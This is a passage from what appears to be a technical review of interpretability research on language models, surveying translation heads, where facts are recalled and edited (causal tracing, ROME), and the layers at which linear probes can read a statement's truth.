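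To find the heads involved, Brinton and colleagues kept a correct translation fixed and compared its probability after the matching source sentence with its probability after a different one. They estimated how much each head contributed to the difference, then repeated the test with three controls. In the first, the model only had to copy a sentence in the same language. In the other two, the target sentence matched neither source, so the model had nothing to translate or copy. One of these used a target in a different language from the sources, and the other used the same language. Head 18 in layer 13 of Llama had an average effect of 1.08 for translation, 0.14 for copying and 0.20 when a target in another language matched neither source. The top heads were in layers 13 and 14 in Llama and layers 15 to 20 in Aya.

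Ablating the ten heads that most favoured correct translations lowered BLEU about twice as much as ablating random heads in the same layers. It also made the models worse at telling right from wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, again by more than ablating random heads did. Brinton and colleagues conclude that the heads aren't only for translation.

Their test of grammar gives weaker support. They measured how much more probability a model assigns to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. Ablating the translation heads reduced this margin in all eight languages in both models, but ablating random heads reduced it by a similar amount in seven of the eight in each model. Heads that work against correct translations offer somewhat better evidence. Ablating them increased the margin in every language, by an average of 0.18 in Llama and 0.07 in Aya, whereas ablating random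 heads slightly reduced it on average. But these increases are only 1 to 2% of the original margins.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence that models reuse general-purpose heads. An induction head copies text that appeared earlier in the prompt. Some copy one token at a time, but Feucht and colleagues found others, which they call concept induction heads, that copy the meaning of a whole word. They identified these heads without using translation. A typical prompt contained a string of random tokens, then a rare word such as "waxwing" (made of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing"), then the same random string again. They looked for heads that, just before the word would reappear, already made its second token more likely. Such a head probably carries the whole word, not just the next token.

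They then ablated the heads while models completed lists of ten words. Without the concept induction heads, Llama-2-7B became worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Without the token-copying heads, it could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense. The heads that carry meaning in translation therefore also carry it in tasks within a single language.

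This result also complicates the controls in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, where a head looks specific to translation if it matters for translating but not for copying a sentence. Feucht and colleagues found that a model can copy ordinary English using either its token-copying heads or the heads that carry meaning. A head that carries meaning might therefore seem unimportant for copying only because the token-copying heads can copy the sentence without it. Synonyms or paraphrases would be a better control. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) gives an early example of overlap, a head in layer 7 of a 40-layer model that copied random tokens exactly but also helped to translate between English, French and German.

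The best evidence for machinery dedicated to translation is that removing a function vector harms translation but hardly affects other benchmarks. But those benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions and don't ask for synonyms or antonyms, so the vector might represent "translate" or something broader, such as "give a word related to this one". Language heads may not be specific to translation either, since a model also has to answer French questions in French. Removing these heads while the model writes in French without translating would test this.

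It seems most likely that models use general-purpose heads to carry meaning and a more specialized signal to trigger translation. Brinton and colleagues also expect a mixture, and think some translation-specific mechanisms probably exist. Studying translation alone can't settle whether circuits are generally specific to tasks.

### Where the components lie

Most of the components are near the middle of the stack, but some are much later:

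| Source | Model | Components | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Crucial heads for word translation | 12–20 and the last two | 0.38–0.63 and above 0.9 |
| *Translation Heads* | Llama-2-7B | Four of the top five translation heads, English to Chinese | 9, 12, 12 and 15 | 0.28–0.47 |
| *Translation Heads* | Gemma-3-4B | Top two language heads, English to French | 17 and 24 | 0.50 and 0.71 |
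| Brinton and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Top translation heads | 13–14 | 0.41–0.44 |
| Brinton and colleagues | Aya-23-8B | Top translation heads | 15–20 | 0.47–0.63 |
| Wu and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B-IT | Initiation features | 12, 13 and 25 | 0.46, 0.50 and 0.96 |

Two of these models also appear in Qian and Scherrer's experiments, and the depths match well. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top heads that Brinton and colleagues found are in the layer where the switch to English took effect and the later layer where the content took effect. In Gemma-3-4B, one of the top two language heads is in layer 17, where content took effect, and the other is in layer 24, where the final choice of language occurred. The match in Gemma may be partly a coincidence, because it involves only two heads and one language pair, and the head in layer 17 carries language rather than content.

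Some of the differences come from the methods. Zhang and colleagues held all other heads fixed, so they couldn't detect a head that works by passing information to a later head. This may be why they found no crucial heads in the early layers, whereas Feucht and colleagues found concept induction heads from the early to the middle layers. Several of these experiments also intervened only at the last position of the prompt, so they missed heads that help compute the meaning of the source sentence at earlier positions.

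Researchers can also choose heads by where they attend instead of by their effect on the output. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026), which describes a system for translating speech as it arrives, selects the eight heads in a Gemma model that most reliably attend to the source word being translated, all within a limited range of later layers. *Token Alignment Heads* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) also describes heads that match source tokens to target tokens. *Translation Heads* found none of these among its top heads in a small Qwen model, and attributes this to the different aims of the two searches. A model needs to track its place in the source sentence as well as the language and the meaning, and it may track its place with different heads at different depths from those it uses for the other two.

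## At what depth are facts recalled?

The standard account of how transformers recall facts comes from experiments on two GPT models, published in 2022 and 2023. In this account, MLPs in the early and middle layers retrieve stored information about a subject at the last token of the subject's name, and attention heads in later layers carry the answer to the end of the prompt. Later studies dispute whether this location matters for editing facts, whether other model families work the same way, and whether a fact has a single location at all.

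### An early site and a late site

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues applied causal tracing to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They gave the model 1,000 factual statements, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle", each cut off just before the answer. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points.

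Restoring clean states reversed this loss most at two sites. The late site was the last token of the prompt in the last layers, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there. The early site was the last token of the subject, where restoring the state after layer 15 (a relative depth of 0.31) recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at the early site recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the late site.

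To check that the MLPs are responsible for the recall, Meng and colleagues repeated the test while holding the subject token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers now had little effect, whereas restoring one in a higher layer worked almost as well as before. A low-layer state seems to depend on the MLPs above it to turn a name into facts, while a higher-layer state already contains the result. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values produced no such difference between layers.

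Meng and colleagues concluded that each middle-layer MLP takes in a representation of the subject and adds remembered properties to it, and that attention later copies the accumulated result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. The exact layer where the effect peaks is less certain than the general region, because Zhang and Nanda found that the peak depends heavily on the use of noise.

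### How the answer reaches the end of the prompt

Causal tracing identifies states that carry useful information, but it doesn't show when the information moves. Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) by preventing the last position from attending to certain earlier positions. In each test, they blocked this attention over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL or five in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. They used about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 XL answered correctly, and about as many for GPT-J.

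Blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle to upper layers reduced the correct answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation, reduced the probability by 35 to 45%, with the largest effect at earlier layers. The last position therefore receives information about the relation before information about the subject. The order was the same when the relation came first in the prompt.

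Geva and colleagues also examined what the subject's state contains by the time the last position uses it. They applied the logit lens at the last subject token and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They then counted how many of these tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words:

> attributes rate = top-scoring tokens found in the paragraphs / 50

The rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the American football player Joe Montana, the top tokens at layer 22 of GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Averaging the subject's token embeddings gave only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so the layers must add most of these associations. The researchers set the outputs of ten consecutive attention parts or MLPs to zero and found that the early MLPs were the main source. But the measure is loose, because a word can appear in a paragraph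 about Montana without being a fact about him.

In the last step, extraction, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to pick one property from the subject's state. Geva and colleagues observed this in about 70% of predictions. They also found that the weights of these heads often link subjects to properties, so the heads may store part of a fact instead of only copying it from the MLPs.

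For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the account would run as follows:

1. In the early layers, MLPs at "Tower" add associations such as "Paris", "France" and "iron" to the residual stream. No position can draw on later words, so the model can't yet tell which of these the prompt will ask for.
2. At the final "of", attention heads collect the information that the answer should be a city.
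3. In the middle to upper layers, heads at "of" use this information to extract "Paris" from the state at "Tower".

Even in this simple case, the fact has one depth at "Tower" and a later one at the final position.

### Why edits work at the wrong layer

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by changing facts in the model's weights. Their editing method, ROME, treats the second matrix of an MLP as a memory that turns a key, which identifies the subject, into a value, which contains its properties. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME finds a value v that makes the model output "Rome", then changes the matrix W so that the tower's key k produces this value:

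> new W = W + (v − W · k) · (C⁻¹ · k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹ · k)ᵀ · k)

The matrix C describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and including it in the edit limits the damage to other memories. If C had no effect and k were (1, 0), the edit would replace the first column of W with v and leave the second column unchanged. A subject with the key (0, 1) would therefore keep its old value. In a standard test on GPT-2 XL, ROME made the model give the new answer 99.8% of the time.

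This success seems to confirm that the facts are where causal tracing placed them. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the two are related for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and edited it separately at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of a chosen false answer:

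> rewrite score = (new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

An edit that raises the probability of "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.99. If editing worked best where a fact is stored, this score would be higher at layers with a strong tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between score and tracing effect was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Causal tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME and a related method could change facts by editing layers 4 to 9.

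ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, models and measures of success. They also designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing, in which the edit had to restore the true answer despite noise added to the subject. Tracing results correlated with success on this task, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

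Both results can hold because tracing identifies the states that carry a fact in the unedited model, while editing only requires a place where a new signal can outweigh the old one. Suppose the MLPs in layers 5 and 9 each add 2 points to the logit of "Paris". An edit in layer 7 that adds 8 points to "Rome" changes the answer, even though layers 5 and 9 still contribute the same amount to "Paris". The edit can work in layer 7 as long as the subject is identifiable from that layer's input and later attention heads still move information from the subject's position.

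The result also fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that a fact could be stored in any middle MLP. It undermines using a successful edit to infer where the fact was originally stored, so evidence for that location has to come from tracing and similar experiments.

One example suggests that a model recalls an edited fact by a different route than the original. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a tool for exploring edits on GPT-2 XL. Under the logit lens, "South", the first word of the correct answer to "Elon Musk was born in", became the top prediction at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top prediction at layer 24. If the edit had only replaced the stored birthplace, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one.

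### The same fact in different words

Benz and colleagues also traced several phrasings of the same fact, and the layer with the strongest effect changed:

| Prompt | Traced layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 | 0.33 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 | 0.25 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 | 0.42 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 | 0.38 |
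| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 | 0.29 |

These five prompts were hand-picked to demonstrate a tool, so they can't show how much traced layers usually vary. The question in the third prompt also differs slightly from the one in the first two. But the first and third prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", and since the model can't attend to later tokens, an uncorrupted run produces the same states at "Tower" in both. The MLPs there perform the same lookup, yet the traced layers differ by four. The difference must come from what happens at later positions or from the random noise that the method adds.

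The answer can also be readable many layers before the traced layer. For the two Space Needle prompts, the logit lens placed "Seattle" among its ten most likely tokens at layers 3 and 2, while the traced layers were 18 and 14.

### Llama and Qwen

The original experiments used only GPT models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) extended them to 17 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The models came from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, and included versions of Llama and Qwen that DeepSeek had trained further on the outputs of its R1 model. For each model, the researchers examined the last token of the subject in 100 facts that the model recalled correctly.

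They first repeated Meng and colleagues' restoration test on the outputs of attention and MLPs separately. In a second test, called severing, they restored a whole state but kept either attention or the MLPs corrupted, to see how much of the recovery depended on that part. In a third test, called knockout, they set the outputs of either attention or the MLPs to zero over five consecutive layers. They then counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject.

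The table shows results for four of the models. The middle columns give the share of the recovery lost when the researchers severed the layers with the most concentrated effects.

| Model | Restoration favours | Lost without MLPs | Lost without attention | Knockout favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Early MLPs | 70% | 31% | Early MLPs |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Early MLPs | 89% | 11% | Early MLPs |
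| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Early attention | 84% | 8% | Early attention |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Early attention | 84% | 0% | Early attention |

Choe and colleagues conclude that GPT and Llama models recall facts mainly through early MLPs, while Qwen models rely mainly on early attention. DeepSeek's models, which were made by further training existing models, generally resembled the originals, which suggests that the difference arises before the further training.

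For Qwen, the severing result contradicts the other two tests, because the recovery depended almost entirely on the MLPs. Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates attention, since information blocked in one attention layer can take another route. They trust the knockout more because it removes the output completely. But the knockout measures whether the model produces words related to the subject, not whether it recalls the particular fact.

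They also looked for a cause. Attention might matter more in Qwen because it has to assemble names that consist of several tokens, such as "Eiffel Tower". When they repeated the restoration test with 100 single-token subjects, however, the difference between the families remained. None of the design features they compared could explain it alone:

- The width of the MLPs doesn't separate the families. Llama-3.1-8B has wider MLPs than Qwen2.5-14B (14,336 against 13,824) and Qwen2.5-1.5B has narrower ones (8,960), yet only the Qwen models favour attention.
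- Qwen2.5-1.5B has 336 attention heads in total and Qwen2.5-14B has 1,920. GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B fall between them and favour MLPs.
- Llama and Qwen both use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, so the type of attention can't account for the difference between them.
- Llama-3.2-1B has a vocabulary much closer in size to Qwen's than to GPT-2's, but its recall resembles GPT-2's.

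Choe and colleagues suspect that the difference between model families comes from a combination of design and training. The families don't divide cleanly, though. In the knockout tests, early attention mattered more than early MLPs in Llama-3.2-3B, results were inconsistent in the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek version of Qwen, and both parts contributed in the 14-billion-parameter version. In the restoration tests, the Qwen models as a group also relied on both.

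### Models that can look ahead

Masked diffusion models offer a test of whether the early site depends on processing text from left to right. These models start with blanks in place of the answer and fill them in over several steps. Each position can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones, so the state at "Tower" can reflect the words "is in the city of" that follow it.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced where facts are recalled in two masked diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, and in two autoregressive models with the same sizes and numbers of layers, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Dream's training began from Qwen's weights, so those two are especially comparable. In all four models, recall involved an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs of early to middle layers, and a late site at the answer position,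 mainly in attention. In Qwen and Dream, early attention also made a secondary contribution.

This partly conflicts with Choe and colleagues' results, which also cover Qwen. Both studies found that early attention matters more in Qwen than in Llama, but they differ on whether it matters more than the MLPs. The models and methods were not identical. Park and Jo tested a 7-billion-parameter version trained to follow instructions, and they checked their tracing with an MLP knockout, which supported the same early location.

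The early peaks were lower and more spread out in the diffusion models. Park and Jo suspected that this was because these models gave the facts lower probabilities, but the difference remained when they compared facts to which both models in a pair gave similar probabilities. When they edited facts at different depths, the edits worked over a broad range of layers and best in the early to middle ones. These layers partly overlapped with the site found by tracing, much as Hase and colleagues had found.

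Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, examined LLaDA's early site more closely. They hid the subject behind blanks instead of adding noise, because blanks also appear in the model's training. Restoring ten neighbouring layers at a time produced one peak in layers 0 to 8 and another in layers 18 to 25. But when they restored single layers, no MLP closed more than about 0.03 of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. They attribute the later peak to the ten-layer window, which adds up many small, partly redundant contributions. Only the attention part of layer 0 had a large effect by itself.

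Combinations of early components recovered much more:

| Components restored | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Attention in layer 0 | 0.24 |
| MLPs in layers 1 to 8 | 0.78 |
| Attention in layer 0 and MLPs in layers 1 to 8 | 0.94 |
| Everything in layers 0 to 8 | 0.94 |

The MLPs' 0.78 may depend on the attention in layer 0, because their saved outputs come from a run in which that attention worked normally. To find out what layer 0 contributes, Guo and colleagues restricted which words the subject could attend to there. Letting it attend only to the words expressing the relation preserved 84% of the layer's effect, while letting it attend only to other parts of the subject's name preserved 21%. The first layer therefore combines the subject with the question, and the next eight MLPs look up the combination. Guo and colleagues found the same mechanism in Dream.

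This reverses part of the order in Geva and colleagues' account, where the subject's state first gathers many properties and the relation later selects one. An ordinary model can't combine subject and relation this early if the relation comes after the subject. So a similar early site can perform a different step in another kind of model. In LLaDA, early attention is also essential, even though the MLPs do most of the looking up. Something similar might explain Qwen's reliance on early attention, but Qwen can't look ahead, so its attention can't be fetching words that come after the subject.

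### Several paths to one fact

Most of these experiments test whole layers or blocks of layers. In a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined individual neurons, the smallest units of an MLP. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how strongly the neuron is active:

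> contribution of a neuron = activation × its output vector

The researchers used the Jacobian lens to interpret these vectors and switched neurons off to test their effects. They found that a model recalls a fact through several paths, and usually gets the fact wrong only after many neurons are changed. The neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, but they can also help recall unrelated facts. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

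Suppose eight neurons in different layers each add 1.5 points to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome", and the rest of the model puts "Rome" ahead by 6. "Paris" then leads by 6 points. Switching off any one neuron still leaves "Paris" ahead by 4.5, but switching off five puts "Rome" ahead. A researcher who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them stored the fact. Restoring a block of layers at a time would instead show a peak wherever several of the neurons happened to be close together.

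Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This helps explain why edits succeed at so many depths, since a vector that means "Rome" in layer 7 probably means something similar in layer 17. It also supports Meng and colleagues' conjecture that it matters little which middle layer stores a fact.

If a fact has several paths, the layer with the highest tracing effect is only the peak of a distribution across layers. The early MLPs can still contribute most, as they seem to in GPT-2 XL, but reporting how much each range of layers contributes would be more accurate than naming one layer as the fact's location. Developers who try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model by blocking one path may leave others open. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,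 Part 2*, found that most of the methods they tested for removing such knowledge appear to hide it instead.

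## At what depth can a model's internal verdict on a statement's truth be read?

For simple facts, a linear probe applied at the final full stop can usually distinguish true statements from false ones by the middle layers, at least in models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. The best-known early experiments focused on one layer per model, which made it seem that truth could be read at a characteristic depth. Later researchers probed every layer and found that the depth varies with the kind of statement, the prompt and the test used to evaluate the probe.

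### The state at the end of a statement

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used activation patching to find where Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers, holds information about a statement's truth. Their prompt began with two labelled examples, a statement that Tokyo is in Japan with the label "TRUE" and one that Hanoi is in Poland with the label "FALSE". A third statement placed Chicago in Canada, and the model had to supply the label. In a second version, Toronto replaced Chicago, which made the third statement true. They copied one state at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, for every position and layer, and scored the result:

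> score = log p("TRUE") − log p("FALSE")

If the model gives "TRUE" a probability of 20% and "FALSE" 80%, the score is −1.39. A patch that swaps these probabilities raises the score to 1.39.

Patching had a large effect in three places. The first was the city's name, probably because the states there identify the city. The second was the end of the prompt, where the output head already favoured words such as "true". The third was the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Marks and Tegmark proposed that the states there hold the statement's truth value, since they come at the end of the statement and changing them changes the label. The deepest of these states was at the full stop in layer 15, a relative depth of 0.38.

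However, the patched states might contain only "Toronto" and "Canada", which a later layer would then compare. Marks and Tegmark also examined the states directly, without labelled examples in the prompt, so that the model was not prompted to judge the statements. When they plotted the states along the two directions of greatest variation, true and false statements on the same topic formed separate clusters. The clusters appeared in the early-middle layers, and somewhat later for statements that joined two facts with "and".

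Models that form such clusters must represent something about truth beyond how probable the text is. False sentences are often improbable, and for plain statements about cities, truth and probability had a correlation of 0.85 in Llama-2-70B. But for negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to tell likely from unlikely text. These probes did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones in some sets where truth and probability conflict.

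Two of their other results limit what one can conclude from layer 15. First, the location varied even within one model. In Llama-2-70B, the states at the end of the statement mattered for sentences about cities but not for sentences about the meanings of Spanish words. Second, the choice of probe mattered. In Llama-2-13B, they added a probe's direction to the end-of-statement states to make the model accept false statements. The direction from the average false state to the average true one closed 77% of the gap between false and true statements, while the direction from logistic regression closed only 13%, although the two directions classified these statements about equally well.

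### Why negation reverses a truth probe

Levinstein and Herrmann had reported in 2023 that truth probes can fail on statements containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this by arguing that truth occupies two dimensions of a model's state, not one. In their model, the state at the end of a statement is a sum:

> a = μ + τ · t_G + τ · p · t_P

Here μ is the average state for the topic. The number τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, which separates true from false whether or not the statement contains "not". The vector t_P is the polarity-dependent direction, whose contribution changes sign with negation:

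| Statement | τ (truth) | p (polarity) | τ · p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia. | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia. | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The last column is 1 whenever the sentence pairs Paris with France, whatever it says about them. The polarity-dependent direction therefore behaves like a measure of whether the two names belong together. Marks and Tegmark had already suggested that some of their probes might be detecting this kind of "close association".

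Both directions can be estimated from labelled statements. Let t_A be half the difference between the average true state and the average false state for affirmative statements, and let t_N be the same for negated ones. If the topics are balanced, the averages cancel and the formula gives t_A = t_G + t_P and t_N = t_G − t_P. It follows that:

> t_G = (t_A + t_N) / 2
>
> t_P = (t_A − t_N) / 2

We can now work out what happens when a probe that uses t_A, and so has seen only affirmative statements, scores a negated one. Measured from the topic's average, the score is:

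> score = τ · (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = τ · (|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The result depends on which vector is longer. If t_G has a length of 2 and t_P a length of 1, a true negated statement scores 3 and a false one −3, so the probe works. If the lengths are swapped, the scores are −3 and 3, and the probe labels every true negated statement false. If the vectors are equally long, both scores are 0 and the probe can't tell the statements apart.

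This kind of reversal occurs in real models. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* fitted a direction to affirmative statements at layer 14 of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B. That direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated statements.

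Bürger and colleagues found the two-dimensional pattern in versions of Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. Their classifier fits the truth direction by least squares and the polarity of the statement by logistic regression, then classifies each state by its position along both (*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, 2025). It distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. On more realistic lies that a model told after being given a scenario, it reached 95%, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. *Social Priors* (2026) uses the same approach on a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Its general direction had an AUROC of 1.0 among both affirmative and negated statements, measured separately.

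In a summary of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger accepts that the general direction could be a combination of features, such as truth in a particular language or at the end of a sentence, rather than a single basic one. But the direction still worked on new topics, new types of statement and sentences that ended in an exclamation mark.

### Two dimensions as a passing stage

Bürger and colleagues examined layer 12 of the 32-layer Llama-3-8B, a relative depth of 0.38. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) infers from their result that models determine truth in their early to middle layers. But a result from one layer can't show whether the truth signal is absent from earlier layers or changes in later ones.

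Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer of four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and two from the Gemma family. They wrote nine sets of statements, each with 1,000 to 2,000 examples, half of them true:

| Task | Example or description | What judging it requires |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | The city of Paris is in France. | One fact |
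| F1 | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | One fact and a negation |
| F2 | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | Two facts |
| F3 | Exactly 2 of these cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Counting over two cities |
| F4 | The same, with five cities | Counting over five cities |
| F5 | The same, with six cities and two countries | Two counts |
| A1 | 37 + 15 = 52 | One operation |
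| A2 | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Two operations |
| A3 | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | Three operations |

Most of the detailed results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 (relative depth 0.13), a probe trained on F0 classified new F0 statements as true or false almost perfectly. A researcher who tested only these statements might have concluded that by layer 4 the model represents whether they are true.

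On negations (F1), the same probe had an AUROC close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10 (relative depth 0.13 to 0.31), so it scored almost every true negation below the false ones. A probe trained on F0 began to classify F1 correctly only in the middle layers.

Poulis and colleagues sought to explain this change by measuring how much of the truth-related variation in the states lay along each of Bürger and colleagues' two directions. At layer 7 (0.22), the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16 (0.50), the general direction accounted for more than the polarity-dependent one, whose share was declining.

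The formula for the negated score predicts this pattern. The affirmative probe gives reversed verdicts on negations while t_P is longer than t_G, is useless on them when the two are equal, and works once t_G is longer. Layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had chosen, happens to be where the two directions matter equally and truth looks most clearly two-dimensional. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional subspace as a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of how models represent truth.

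Marks and Tegmark had reported signs of the same transition in an appendix. In early layers of Llama-2-13B, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was opposite to the one for their negations. The two directions were roughly at right angles by layer 12 of 40 (relative depth 0.30) and eventually lined up. These stages occur in the same order in both models, but at different depths.

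Poulis and colleagues conclude that probes in the early layers pick up surface features, mainly sentence polarity. But polarity alone can't explain the success at layer 4, because every F0 statement is affirmative. The early state is better described as encoding whether the city and the country belong together, but not yet how "not" changes the claim. That requires some knowledge of the world, though not a verdict on the statement's truth. It is also consistent with a model being able to detect a mismatch between "Paris" and "Australia" without first retrieving "France".

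The direction also changed with depth. For F0 to F3, probes from the later layers pointed in similar directions, which differed from those of the early-layer probes. A truth monitor fitted at layer 8 therefore couldn't simply be reused at layer 20.

### Facts early, sums and counts later

Truth became readable early for the simple factual tasks and much later for arithmetic. At layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, truth was already almost perfectly readable for the factual task F0, but a probe trained on the arithmetic task A1 reached an AUROC of only about 0.65 on A1 itself. By layer 25, 78% of the way through the model, the A1 probe worked well and also transferred to the factual tasks F0 to F2, with an average AUROC of 0.96. True and false equations became harder to separate at any layer as the number of operations increased.

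Statements about counts showed a similar delay, but only when the model had to count to check them. "Exactly 2 of these cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" is true if both cities are in France, so the model can check two facts without keeping a tally. Truth became readable for these two-city statements (F3) at about the same depth as for the simple facts. When Poulis and colleagues lengthened the list to three cities, the score of a probe trained and tested on the same task fell from nearly 1.0 to about 0.8. Lengthening it to four or five made little further difference, so the need to count seems to matter more than the length of the list.

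The harder tasks did not share one direction either. A probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of 0.57 on F4, barely better than guessing, although a probe trained on F4 reached 0.82. A probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on those with three. Probes failed to generalize to harder tasks in all four models.

The experiments only partly support the conclusion that models recall facts early and compute results late. Harder statements were also longer, and Poulis and colleagues didn't measure whether the models could answer the questions themselves. If a model can't work out (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) in one pass, no layer will contain the right verdict for a probe to find, so *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* recommends checking a model's behaviour first.

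*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also places the strongest signal for truthfulness in the middle of the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B. Scores for a concept related to reasoning instead fell below their starting level between layers 6 and 14 and recovered at layer 15 (0.58).

Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, fitted truth directions to 64 true and 64 false arithmetic statements, such as the false claim that the sum of 35 and 34 is 70. The prompts told the models to classify each statement, and Bae read the state at the last token of the question. A layer counted as validated if its direction had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on statements it hadn't been fitted to. The first validated layers were:

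| Model | First validated layer | Layers in the model | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 42 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 14 | 32 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21 | 80 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 18 | 36 | 0.50 |

In three of the models, arithmetic truth passed the threshold about halfway through the layers. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it passed at a similar layer number, which is much earlier relative to that model's total depth.

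Bae then used the arithmetic directions to study puzzles in which statements refer to one another's truth. For example, statement A might say that B is true, B that C is false, and C that A is false and B is true. The only consistent solution is that A and B are true and C is false, but you can't find it by evaluating the statements one after another, because each depends on another in a circle. Bae also wrote matching puzzles with the same solutions but no circle.

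At each model's best layer, the directions separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.85 in the matching non-circular puzzles, but only 0.44 to 0.51, about the same as guessing, in the circular ones. So a statement can have a definite truth value that these directions can't detect just after the model has read the question. The signal can also fade in later layers. In Llama-3.3-70B, the average score leaned away from the correct answer from layer 48 (relative depth 0.60) onwards, even for the non-circular puzzles.

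### What changes when the model is told to judge

Poulis and colleagues also tested prompts that ask for a verdict, with the question "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. They read the state at the final colon and compared the resulting truth directions with the original ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

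For simple facts, the two directions became almost orthogonal. Other requests for a judgement, such as "TRUE or FALSE?", gave directions that were close to one another but still unlike the original. Probes trained on bare statements also became unreliable when the prompt asked for a judgement. Their performance dropped sharply at particular layers for F0 and F1, and was much worse overall for the counting tasks.

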